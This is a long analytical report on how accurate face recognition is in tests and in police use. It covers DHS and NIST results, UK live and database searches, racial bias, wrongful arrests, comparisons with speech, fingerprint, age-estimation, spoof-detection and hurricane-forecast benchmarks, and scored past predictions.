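In 2021, DHS tested 50 combinations of cameras and algorithms. Three quarters of the errors occurred when the camera took the photo, according to Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains*, so a perfect algorithm would have removed only a quarter of them. SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS announces results of 2022 Biometric Technology Rally* reports that the best combination in 2022 identified 97% of people walking in groups, in under two seconds each. Several algorithms matched 99% of the faces that the cameras captured, according to Defense Daily. If the best combination used one of those algorithms, its camera missed about 2% of people, and halving the algorithm's errors would have raised the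 share of people identified only to 97.5%.

Arun Vemury, who leads the DHS biometrics centre, told Defense Daily that cameras sometimes failed to detect a face and took no picture. In 2020, cameras failed to capture 6% of unmasked faces and 14% of masked ones, according to Biometric Update. Masks therefore caused failures in image capture as well as in matching.

The choice of camera also affected demographic gaps. MeriTalk reported that in the 2022 rally, about 26 combinations identified at least 95% of people with medium skin tones, but only nine did so for every skin tone. Some systems poorly exposed photos of people with darker skin and, to a lesser extent, very light skin.

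Real airports have problems that a mock-up leaves out. In 2018 the DHS inspector general reviewed a pilot that photographed passengers leaving the United States and found it confirmed the identity of only 85% of them. The causes included poor network connections, too few staff and rushed boarding after delays. Comparable error rates for today's gates are hard to find. Border officers have publicised some successes. According to a press release that Grother and colleagues cite, officers at Dulles airport near Washington caught three people using someone else's documents within 40 days of starting face checks. The number of impostors they missed in that time is unknown.

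### Picking a few faces out of a crowd

Live face recognition compares everyone who passes a camera with a watchlist. Almost none of those people are on the list, so false alerts can outnumber true ones even when the false alert rate sounds low. Suppose 100,000 people pass and ten are on the watchlist. A system with a 90% hit rate and a false alert rate of 1 in 1,000 would find nine of the ten and produce about 100 false alerts, so only about 8% of its alerts would be correct.

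| False alert rate | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 1 in 5,700 | 18 | 9 | 34% |
| 1 in 57,000 | 2 | 9 | 84% |

Police guidance in England and Wales suggests a false alert rate below 1 in 1,000 for most operations. A force could barely meet that standard and still have more than nine in ten of its alerts be wrong. The share of wrong alerts also depends on how many people in the crowd are on the watchlist. If 100 of the 100,000 people were on it, the system in the top row would produce 90 true alerts and 100 false ones.

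Early trials had results like those in the top row. Germany's federal police tested three systems on 200 volunteer commuters at Mainz railway station in 2006 and 2007. With false alerts held to 1 in 1,000, the hit rate reached about 60% in daylight but only 10–20% at night. For a trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station in 2017 and 2018, the interior ministry reported a hit rate above 80% with slightly fewer false alerts. The miss rate was roughly half the daylight rate at Mainz 11 years earlier, though the stations and their lighting differed.

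At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, South Wales Police received 2,470 alerts, and 2,297 of them were wrong. The force blamed poor watchlist photos. Cardiff University researchers who evaluated the force's trials observed no overt racial discrimination but warned that the make-up of the watchlists might explain this, according to the news article *Use of facial recognition tech 'dangerously irresponsible'*.

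In London, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex studied six Metropolitan Police trials and reported in 2019 that only eight of 42 alerts were verifiably correct. The police preferred to divide false alerts by all the faces scanned, which gave an error rate of about 1 in 1,000. Both calculations can be right. The share of alerts that are correct matters to someone stopped after an alert, while the error rate per face scanned matters to someone deciding whether to walk past the camera. A similar dispute arose in 2026 over a trial in Western Australia that scanned 1.38 million faces and led to 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The nine errors amount to about 1 in 153,000 faces scanned, but a much larger share of the alerts.

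Britain's National Physical Laboratory (2023) has since tested police systems more carefully, in a study for the Metropolitan Police. Actors joined the crowd at five live deployments in 2022. At the recommended threshold, NEC's software found 89% of them and, with a watchlist of 10,000, raised one false alert per 6,000 people. At looser thresholds, false alerts fell disproportionately on black people, so whether the racial gap had any practical effect depended on the threshold.

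### One system, two hit rates

Essex Police used different software, from the Israeli company Corsight, and commissioned two studies of it. At the force's threshold of 55, the software found nearly nine in ten of the people it should have in one study, and about half in the other.

The higher figure comes from the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a test of the software on the stored London video. With a watchlist of 18,000, the software found 89% of the actors and gave one false alert per 5,700 people. The actors had walked through the camera's zone on sunny days and had been told not to look down at their phones. Even so, the hit rate ranged from 84% at Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus.

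University of Cambridge researchers instead sent 188 actors past police vans operating in Chelmsford. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the cameras identified about half of those on the watchlist. The share missed was therefore more than four times that in the laboratory's test. The street, the camera positions and the way people walked all differed between the two tests, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the gap.

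The two studies also disagreed about demographic gaps. Both found that the software recognised black men best, but only the Cambridge researchers found a statistically significant gap in hits between ethnic groups. They recorded six false alerts, and four involved black people, who made up a quarter of the sample. If ethnicity made no difference, a result at least that lopsided would occur about 4% of the time. The National Physical Laboratory found no significant gap in false alerts at the same threshold. But even with a watchlist of 180,000, only three of its actors triggered any, too few to rule out a large gap.

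When Essex bought the system, it had NIST and DHS laboratory results from July 2022 that the supplier had provided, according to an equality assessment by Essex Police (2026). NIST's results showed almost no gap between groups in Corsight's missed matches, so they gave no reason to expect the gap in hits that appeared in Chelmsford. The NIST and Chelmsford tests used different groupings and conditions, and perhaps different versions of the software.

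Essex Police paused its deployments after the Cambridge study and asked Corsight for improvements. It resumed them at the same threshold of 55. According to the force's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the chief scientific adviser to the police had advised against a threshold above 55, because the system would miss more offenders, and against one below 50 without exceptional need.

In 22 deployments since then, the system made 353,000 attempted matches and produced 173 alerts. These led to 143 interventions and 57 arrests, with no false matches, according to Biometric Update. With a watchlist of 18,000, the laboratory's rate of 1 in 5,700 would have meant about 62 false alerts, and a watchlist of 1,800 would have meant about six. The improved software may have done better than the test predicted. But 30 alerts led to no intervention, and if officers never spoke to those people, they may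 not know whether the matches were right. The figures also can't show how many people on the watchlist the system missed.

### Searching the police database

British police also search for suspects after a crime by comparing a picture from a security camera or phone with about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. They run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The ministry had commissioned a test of the database's software, which the German company Cognitec made.

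The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports that, without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches of a gallery of 180,000 photos. The results with a threshold were less reassuring. The table shows how often a search for someone not in the gallery returned at least one false candidate.

| Threshold | Enrolled people found | False positives, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
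|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The Home Office said that the software found over 99% of enrolled people at the setting police use. In the table, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. At 0.80, the false positive rate for black women was nearly 100 times the rate for white women. The gallery police search is also about 100 times as large as the test gallery, so false positives at the same threshold would be much more common than in the test.

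A stricter threshold removed the false positives but made the hit rates less equal. At 0.90, the software found 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of black people.

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision a month later. In laboratory tests, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered the hit rate by only seven percentage points. Pictures from real crimes are worse, so genuine matches probably score lower and more of them fall below the threshold. Many of the lost leads may also have been false. Nobody can say how many genuine matches the stricter setting missed without knowing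 how many of the original 56% were correct.

Scottish figures suggest that many possible matches do not lead to an identification. In 2023–24, Police Scotland made 4,006 searches of this database and a separate one of child abuse images, and got 81 positive matches, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner. The software found 99.9% of people in the laboratory, but only 2% of these searches succeeded. The two rates measure different things, because many suspects have no custody photo for the software to find. An analyst could not have predicted the Scottish result from the laboratory score alone.

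The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after the police chiefs did. Emily Keaney, its deputy commissioner, called this disappointing in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). By then, the Home Office had bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia, and police had reissued their training and guidance.

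### Why old algorithms stay in use

British police began searching the national database by face in about 2014 and did not update the algorithm until 2021, so they kept the original software while the best algorithms cut their errors about 18-fold. Wilding and Boffey write that the Home Office tested the new version in 2022 and reported that it made seven times as many correct matches as the old one.

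The version of Cognitec's software installed in 2021 was 5.5, released in 2020. Police were still using it in December 2025, when the current version was 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. By 2019, NIST had already tested an Idemia search algorithm and found no detectable false positive gap. Police planned to begin operational tests of an Idemia algorithm in 2026.

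An agency that replaces its algorithm has to make new templates for its whole gallery. At 1.4 seconds per photo, the slower of two example speeds given by Grother and colleagues, 19 million photos would take 100 processors only about three days. Buying and testing the software takes much longer. The Home Office commissioned its test in winter 2023 and published the results two years later. An agency also has to choose a new threshold and retrain its staff.

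If the best miss rate halves every 21.5 months, as it did at strict thresholds from 2013 to 2018, an agency that waits seven years to upgrade will miss about 15 times as many people as it would with the best new software. Grother advises agencies to write regular upgrades into their contracts.

### How well people check the matches

Police forces usually say that a person makes the final decision, but matching unfamiliar faces is hard. In two standard tests in which people judged whether two photos showed the same person, they had error rates of up to 32.5% and 34%, according to Policing Insight.

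Checking a list of candidates is harder still, because the software has picked the people in the gallery who look most like the suspect. David White and colleagues tested this in 2015 with software that screens Australian passport applications. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adults and more than 60% of those for children. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specially trained facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better, which suggests that training and selection can help even though routine practice does not.

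Human review removes obvious mistakes, such as a match between people of clearly different ages. It is least reliable for close lookalikes, which are also the false matches a good algorithm is most likely to produce. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), similarly argues that because algorithms are often more accurate than people, people may be unable to correct the algorithms' errors.

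In November 2026, Britain's police inspectorate reported that some investigators thought a match was evidence, although official guidance treats it only as a lead. Inspectors also found that users had uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, according to Bot Mutiny. A year and a half earlier, the same inspectorate had urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

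### From a match to a wrongful arrest

Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit began with a poor image from a shop camera, which filmed a man in a cap stealing watches in October 2018. In March 2019 the Michigan State Police searched for the face using software with algorithms from NEC and Rank One, and the software returned Williams's old driving licence photo. Both companies had recently made large improvements, so even a slightly old version could have been much less accurate than the latest one. It is hard to tell from public accounts how old the installed software was.

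Detectives then showed a set of photos to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not been in the shop, and the contractor picked Williams. This added little evidence, because the software had already chosen Williams for his resemblance to the man in that video, and a person comparing the same pictures was likely to make the same mistake. Police arrested Williams in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone on a face recognition result alone, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one.

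In January 2019, a shoplifting suspect in Woodbridge, New Jersey, gave officers a fake driving licence before fleeing. Police had the licence photo searched using face recognition, which matched it to Nijeer Parks, who had been 30 miles away at the time. The photo was a portrait, so a better camera would not have prevented the arrest, but checking where Parks had been could have cleared him. He spent ten days in jail, and prosecutors took months to drop the case.

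British police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, in early 2026 for a burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. The Cognitec software released in 2020 had matched his photo to an image from security footage. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that an officer had also compared the pictures and judged that they showed the same man. Choudhury, who is 26 and has a beard, said the suspect looked about 18 and had no facial hair. He told police he could prove he had been in work meetings in Southampton that day, but they held him for nearly ten hours. His photo was in the database only because of an earlier wrongful arrest.

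In recent American cases, courts have focused on police failure to corroborate face recognition matches. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 for cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed in November 2026 and held that the constitution forbids arrests based only on an AI match. According to Osorio's complaint, the department's own policy already treated matches only as leads.

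A Tennessee grandmother spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, and lost her home because she couldn't pay her bills. Her lawsuit alleges that police treated a face recognition match as sufficient grounds for arrest (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). Police in Jacksonville, Florida, made the same mistake, according to *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026).

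A more accurate algorithm would probably have prevented some of these arrests. But when the culprit isn't in the gallery, an investigative search still returns the closest lookalikes, and a larger gallery makes them more convincing. Checking the suspect's whereabouts would have helped in every case where the suspect had an alibi, whichever algorithm the police used.

### Solved cases and missing counts

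Face recognition has also helped police solve crimes they might not have solved otherwise, or not as quickly. After a gunman killed five people at a Maryland newspaper in 2018, police used it to identify Jarrod Ramos, who refused to give his name, because a fingerprint search was taking too long. New York police made 2,878 arrests in the first five years of using the technology, according to FAS. Police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children. In 2023 an American operation against child sex trafficking identified or arrested 68 suspects.

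In London, live face recognition cameras led to more than 1,300 arrests between January 2024 and September 2025, some for rape and domestic abuse, according to Home Office figures that Wilding and Booth cite. An arrest count doesn't show how many of those people police would have found anyway, or how many were later convicted. In Essex, the Cambridge researchers found no noticeable effect on crime, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch.

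The harms are just as hard to count. FAS lists at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, while CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* puts the number at over a dozen. In most of these cases, someone learned that police had used face recognition and then went to a lawyer or a journalist. Other people who were wrongly arrested may never find out why police suspected them.

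Wilding and Boffey write that British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from national database searches by November 2025. Within months, Choudhury's case was public, and South Wales Police had paid damages to a man it had held for 13 hours after a face recognition match. It is not known how many people police have questioned, but not arrested, because of a false match.

To calculate an error rate, a police force would have to record every search, including what the reviewer decided and whether later evidence confirmed it. Some searches would stay unresolved because police would never learn who was in the picture. In November 2026, the British Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) announced plans for a law on police face recognition and a new independent body to enforce standards. If that body required such records, it could compare two forces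 that use the same algorithm but different review procedures, which can't be done with laboratory tests of the software.

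## Other long-running tests, from speech to storm forecasts

Face recognition is a single case, so it can't show whether sudden breaks, saturated tests and gaps between test and use are normal. At least five other capabilities have public test records that span ten years or more.

### Speech

In the 1990s NIST began testing how well software transcribes telephone calls, many of them between strangers discussing a set topic. The usual measure is the word error rate (WER):

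WER = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words actually spoken

If someone says "send the report on Friday" and the software writes "send a report Friday", one of the five words is wrong and one is missing, so the word error rate (WER) is 40%. All words count equally, so missing a "not" raises the WER as much as missing an "um".

IBM, a regular entrant, reported error rates of 43% in 1995 and 15.2% in 2004. The recordings differed, but the error rate had halved roughly every six years. Progress then nearly stopped, and the best systems didn't reach a rate just under 7% until 2016, five years later than the earlier trend would have predicted.

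Deep neural networks ended the plateau. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (2011), Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu replaced the statistical model that matched sounds to speech units with a deep network. The word error rate on one set of calls fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. Both versions were trained on the same recordings, so the gain came from the method, not extra data. Nobody can rule out extra data as a cause of the similar jump in face recognition accuracy.

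In 2016 Microsoft researchers reported "human parity", with a WER of 5.8% against 5.9% for professional transcribers. The next year IBM researchers had people transcribe the same calls more carefully and measured a human WER of 5.1%, slightly better than their own system's 5.5%. On calls between friends and relatives, Microsoft measured a human WER of 11.3% and IBM measured 6.8%. Whether software had matched people therefore depended partly on how carefully the people transcribed.

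Other kinds of speech were much harder. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five large companies' systems on recorded interviews and found an average WER of 19% for white speakers and 35% for black speakers. In a 2018 competition that used distant microphones at real dinner parties, the best entry had a WER of about 46%. These figures are old now, but they came after the claims of human parity.

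### Fingerprints

NIST ran a large fingerprint search test in 2012 and did not repeat it until 2025. In *Fingerprint Vendor Technology Evaluation*, Watson, Fiumara and colleagues reported the 2012 results for 18 developers, with galleries of up to five million people. The new test uses equivalent data, so it is close to an exact repeat. The table compares the best results from 2012 with those of one strong entrant in the new test, reported in NIST's *Neurotechnology+0106* (2026), at an FPIR of 0.001. Each row covers about 10,000 searches for enrolled people.

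| Prints searched | People in gallery | Best miss rate, 2012 | Neurotechnology, May 2026 | Approximate misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two index fingers | 1.6 million | 0.27% | 0.02% | 27, then 2 |
| Four fingers of one hand | 3 million | 0.45% | 0.02% | 45, then 2 |
| Ten fingers, pressed flat | 3 million | 0.09% | 0.00% | 9, then 0 |
| Ten fingers, rolled | 5 million | 0.10% | 0.06% | 10, then 6 |

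Idemia says its own errors fell five- to tenfold, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale*. Idemia missed only 0.01% with ten rolled fingers, so the small gain in the last row reflects one company's weakness, not a limit of the technology.

The two-finger results imply that errors halved about every three and a half years, but two misses are too few to measure a trend. The true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.002% to 0.07%, and the halving time from about two to seven years. Even with no misses in 10,000 searches, the true miss rate could be 0.03%. More searches would narrow these ranges, and in April 2025 NIST was planning to add larger datasets.

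There are also signs of label errors. With ten rolled fingers, Neurotechnology's algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.33% of searches, but in most of those searches it ranked the right person second. Idemia's failure rate was 0.29% and Thales's was 0.28%, according to Biometric Update's *Thales makes strong debut in NIST’s FRIF fingerprint biometrics benchmark*. The gallery may have held some people under two identities, which would explain why three unrelated algorithms failed at nearly the same rate.

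As with the gap in the face search tests, we can't tell when the errors fell during the 13 years without results. Neurotechnology's 2026 entry includes software for running neural networks, so the method has at least partly changed. During those years, many tenders relied on the 2012 test, according to a Neurotechnology manager quoted in Biometric Update's *Neurotechnology, Innovatrics score high marks in NIST fingerprint biometrics test*. Only four developers had entered the new test by December 2025, so it may not include the best software.

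Searches with marks from crime scenes, which are often smudged or partial, are far from solved. NIST tests them separately. *Friction Ridge Technology Evaluations at NIST* (Fiumara, 2025) reports that, on marks supplied by the Department of Defense, Idemia had cut its miss rate from 17.5% to 6.2%, the lowest of any developer, at an FPIR of 0.01. The 6.2% rate is about 300 times Neurotechnology's miss rate with two clean index fingers, even though Idemia was allowed more false positives.

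In the same results, Beijing Hisign's latest entry was better than its first for investigations but much worse for automatic identification. It ranked the right person first in 95.1% of searches, up from 92.6%, but its miss rate at the threshold rose from 17.9% to 52.7%.

### Age estimation

NIST has compared age-estimation software on the same photos a decade apart. In 2014 it tested algorithms on about six million visa photos. The best algorithm's estimates were off by 4.3 years on average, and 67% fell within five years of the true age. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, ran six new algorithms on the same photos. Five of them beat the old record, and the best had an average error of 3.1 years.

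That is a 28% fall in ten years, a halving time of about 22 years. Hanaoka and colleagues credit advances in deep neural networks, the same kind of method that cut face search errors 18-fold in under five years. Many of the same companies enter both tests. A forecaster who knew in 2014 that neural networks were about to transform face analysis could not have predicted from that alone how much any particular task would improve.

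Progress has probably been slow because a photo doesn't fully determine a person's age. Two people born on the same day can look five years apart, and no algorithm can tell from one picture which of them has aged unusually. Hanaoka (2025) gives some evidence for this in *FATE*. When Idemia's software also received an earlier photo of the same person and their age when it was taken, its average error fell from 3.02 to 1.99 years. This was a larger improvement than a decade of development had produced, though some of it may come from knowing roughly how old the person was.

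The average error is also a poor guide to how well this software does its main job, which is keeping children from buying alcohol or entering adult websites. A shop might ask for identification from anyone who looks under 25, so the important measure is how often a 17-year-old passes for 25 or older. On photos taken at immigration offices, the lowest such rate fell from 4.7% among the six algorithms of May 2024 to 1.9% among 33 algorithms by August 2025. Over the same period, the lowest average error for people aged 18 to 24 on those photos fell proportionally much less, from 3.0 to 2.2 years.

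Some of that rapid improvement came from new entrants. Idemia, which had the 1.9% rate, did not take part in May 2024, so its software may already have been that good by then. Later gains have been steady but small, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*.

### Spoof detection

A spoof is a fake meant to fool a biometric system, such as a printed photo, a silicone fingerprint or a mask. Researchers have run the LivDet competitions since 2009 to test software that tries to detect spoofs of fingerprints, irises and faces. The organisers keep adding new kinds of spoof because attackers keep coming up with them. Schuckers (2026), in *Challenges in Biometrics*, reports that algorithms are improving but that spoof detection is "still not a solved problem".

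Scores can get worse from one competition to the next even if the software improves. The best entry in the 2017 iris competition accepted about 15% of fakes and rejected about 3% of live eyes. In 2020 the organisers added new attacks, including artificial eyes and the eyes of dead people. That year's winner accepted 59% of fakes, weighted across the types of attack, and rejected under 1% of live eyes. The average of the two error rates rose from about 9% to about 30%. The new attacks probably explain much of the rise, though only a few teams entered in 2020 and the winner was less likely to reject live eyes.

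Repeating the old test exactly would remove this problem, but a score on fakes from 2009 shows only whether software has improved against the methods attackers used then, and attackers have since changed their methods. An old test using photos of cooperative travellers keeps most of its value because people's faces do not change in response to the software.

Attacks can also become easier while the defences stay the same. Schuckers describes a scheme that sorts attacks by the time, skill and equipment they need. An attack with a printed photo takes a layperson less than a day. Showing a deepfake to the camera is in the hardest category, which requires an expert and more than a week. But Schuckers also quotes a 2024 account of face-swapping tools that work in real time from a single photo. If such tools spread, many more people could carry out an attack that a buyer had assumed was rare, and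 the product's test score would not change.

Attackers can also bypass the camera and feed a deepfake directly into the software as if the camera had captured it. The international standard for testing spoof detection covers fakes shown to a sensor, and a separate standard for injected images was still in development in June 2026. A system could therefore pass every test in the first standard and have no protection against injected images.

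### Storm forecasts

Of these long-running tests, hurricane forecasting comes closest to measuring performance in real use. The US National Hurricane Center forecasts where a storm will go and how strong it will become, then compares each forecast with what the storm did. It publishes individual errors for its Atlantic forecasts going back to 1970. Developers can't train on storms that haven't happened yet, and the scored forecasts are the same ones people use to decide whether to evacuate.

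Seasons differ in difficulty, so a smaller error this year may only mean easier storms. Forecasters therefore compare models on the same storms, and measure each against a simple baseline that uses only past storms and the current storm's recent behaviour:

Skill = (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

If the baseline is wrong by 200 miles and a forecast by 80, the forecast has a skill of 60%. A skill of zero means the forecast is no more accurate than the baseline.

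The older methods were still improving when AI models arrived. The official track forecasts of 2024 set accuracy records at every time period (Cangialosi and Martinez, *Forecast Verification Report*, 2025). Those forecasts drew heavily on physics-based models, which calculate how the atmosphere will change. Google DeepMind's hurricane model, released in June 2025, learned patterns from past weather and 45 years of storm records. In preliminary figures, it was the best model that season for both track and intensity in the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific (Local 10, *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out*, 2025). The main US physics-based model had an average five-day error of over 500 miles on Hurricane Melissa (Gizmodo, *This AI aced hurricane season in 2025*).

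The European weather centre's AI model also beat the official track forecasts in 2025, but it showed essentially no skill at predicting intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Large-scale winds steer a storm, but its strength depends on a small core that global weather data capture poorly. DeepMind's use of detailed storm records may explain why its model predicted intensity better. A city deciding whether to evacuate needs both forecasts, so a good track score alone would not have been enough reason to rely on the European model.

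One season is also a small sample. The Atlantic had only 13 named storms in 2025, and forecasts of the same storm tend to have similar errors, so a single storm like Melissa can change a model's average a lot. The 2026 results make luck a less likely explanation. Up to 6 September, DeepMind's model had the lowest track errors of any publicly available model in the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific, and again beat the official forecasts, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

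The centre's forecasters could see the model's output in both seasons. According to the National Weather Service, they spent much of 2025 testing the new tools and began using them as guidance as they gained experience. The official forecast combines several models with human judgement, so it can remain less accurate than the best model for some time. Even when a test uses real storms, a model's score shows the accuracy forecasters could achieve with it rather than the accuracy of the forecasts the public already receives.

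### Is face recognition typical?

The table compares the six series by whether a new method changed the trend, whether the task has an opponent who adapts, and how closely the test resembles real-world use.

| Series | Effect of a new method | Opponent | Likeness to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face search | Errors fell 18-fold in under five years | Few in the main tests | Moderate: real photos, but no live cameras or reviewers |
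| Speech | Ended a long plateau | None | Low for interviews and noisy rooms |
| Fingerprints | Unknown, because of the 13-year gap | None in these tests | High for clean prints, low for crime scene marks |
| Age estimation | Errors fell 28% in ten years | None in these tests | Moderate: real photos, but the average error hides the costly mistakes |
| Spoof detection | No stable trend to break | Yes, and it adapts | Declines as attacks change |
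| Storm forecasts | AI models took the lead in their first full season | None | Very high |

Neural networks improved results in most of these series, so face recognition was typical in the direction of its change but not in the size. The 2011 speech results gave good reason to expect that the same methods would help with faces, but a forecast of a one-third cut in errors would have been far too cautious for face search and too optimistic for age estimation. The amount of usable information in the input may explain part of the difference. A good portrait contains nearly everything needed to recognise someone, but not enough to determine their exact age.

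Organisers tend to drop tests that become too easy or attract no entrants, so these series probably leave out tasks that software solved quickly or that hardly anyone worked on. Six cases are also too few to separate the three features, since only spoof detection has an opponent that adapts during the series.

The gap between easy and hard conditions varied greatly from test to test. The word error rate in interviews was roughly three to seven times the rate on the standard telephone calls, while the miss rate for crime scene marks was about 300 times the rate for two clean fingerprints, so a forecaster can't predict errors in use by multiplying a test's error rate by a fixed factor. The factor grows as software approaches a perfect score on clean inputs, because most of the remaining errors come from conditions the test leaves out.

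## Predictions about face recognition, scored

People have made public predictions about face recognition since at least 2001, and some can now be checked against measurements. A prediction can be scored only if it has a date and names something that somebody later measured. The direction and size of a predicted change need separate scores, because a forecaster can be right that errors will fall but badly wrong about how much. Many statements that sound like forecasts, such as "the technology doesn't work", describe the present, so they can be accurate when made but still be a poor guide to the next ten years.

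The surviving predictions are a biased sample. Companies keep confident articles online, campaign groups archive their press releases, and journalists quote striking claims. Someone who correctly expected moderate improvement probably left no record of it. The share of surviving predictions that came true is therefore weak evidence of how well experts forecast in general, though the mistakes are still informative. None of the forecasters below gave a probability, so we can't check whether they were over- or underconfident.

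Some well-known warnings and promises are too vague to score. Project On Government Oversight's *Facing the Future of Surveillance* (2019) warns that "we are creeping towards" a "world without anonymity", but almost any spread of cameras would fit that description. *Facial Recognition*, from the American privacy group EPIC, calls the technology "inherently susceptible to error", which would be true of any system that ever made a mistake.

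### Early promises and early critics

Police used face recognition on the crowd at the Super Bowl in Tampa, Florida, in early 2001. In *Face Recognition Technology*, Bowyer (2004) collected what people said about it afterwards. *Time* magazine called the system "disguise-proof" and said it could pick out someone who had grown a beard and put on sunglasses. Bowyer, a computer scientist, thought this wildly optimistic, and he was right about the software of the day. By about 2023, algorithms could do something like what *Time* had described. They could find Grother's portrait among 12 million people from a photo with sunglasses, though masks still caused many misses. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the head of a biometrics company said that face recognition might have "foiled the whole plot", a claim nobody can test.

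The critics had better evidence. Stanley and Steinhardt wrote *Drawing a Blank* (2002), about Tampa's street cameras, for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group. The ACLU's *Poor Performance of Tampa's Face-Recognition Technology* (2002) called the system an "overhyped failure" and reported that, according to its logs, it had never identified anyone in the police database. Police scrapped the system in August 2003 because it had not recognised a single wanted person in two years (Security Sales & Integration, *Tampa Police Nix Facial Recognition*, 2003). The following month the ACLU called the technology "a dud" after a test at Boston's Logan airport, where false positives were so frequent that each workstation needed at least two operators.

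Bowyer reports that a system tested at Palm Beach airport in 2002 recognised volunteers in 455 of 958 images, or 47%. It also raised false alarms on about 0.4% of the 10,000 face images it captured each day. Those images showed about 5,000 people, which works out to roughly one false alarm per 125 people. In London in 2022, NEC's software found 89% of the actors and raised one false alert per 6,000 people, about a fiftieth of the Palm Beach rate. The comparison is rough because the watchlists and cameras differed.

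The ACLU's claims hold up well as descriptions. They were also a fair guide to live surveillance for some time, since more than nine in ten alerts at the 2017 Cardiff football final were still wrong. A city that took the ACLU's advice and bought nothing in 2002 probably lost little. But the ACLU also wrote of "fatal flaws" in *Flaws in Face-Recognition at Palm Beach Airport* (2002), and anyone who took that to mean permanent flaws was wrong.

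In the same press release, the ACLU predicted that errors would presumably increase as police added photos to the database. This is right about false alarms for most algorithms, but misses grow much more slowly. NIST found in 2014 that a tenfold larger gallery multiplied the error rate by only about 1.2. In the October 2018 round, NEC's best algorithm for top-rank searches missed 0.26% of people in a gallery of 640,000 and 0.31% in one of 12 million. Someone who expected a nationwide search to be hopeless because a small one had failed would have been wrong about investigations, where a person reviews the candidates anyway.

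Bowyer predicted that engineers would never completely eliminate false positives. Nobody can prove that, but 22 years later the best algorithms still wrongly match nearly all identical twins to each other. The prediction has lasted because better software doesn't change the fact that some people look alike, or remove the trade-off between false matches and missed matches when setting a threshold. Bowyer also pointed out a tension in the critics' case, since a technology that doesn't work can hardly be a serious threat to privacy. Bowyer suggested that both criticisms could hold if the technology did not work yet but eventually would, which is roughly what happened.

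### As fast as Moore's law

In April 2018 Grother and Brian Martin, a research director at Idemia, said that face recognition was improving at least as fast as Moore's law, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches*. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The natural equivalent for face recognition is an error rate that halves every two years.

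The remark was accurate about the recent past. Between 2013 and 2018, errors on NIST's repeated search test halved every 13.5 to 21.5 months, depending on the measure. Neither speaker said how long the pace would last, but it continued for a few more years. At a strict threshold, the lowest miss rate halved about every 18 months between June 2018 and March 2021, or about every 20 months after allowing for the photos NIST removed during that period. After 2022, errors on border photos fell far more slowly.

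NIST was more careful in November 2018. Grother and colleagues predicted that "further gains can be expected", but left open whether the "revolution" of 2013–2018 would continue or give way to a more evolutionary phase. Further gains came, but this was a very safe prediction because errors had fallen in every earlier round.

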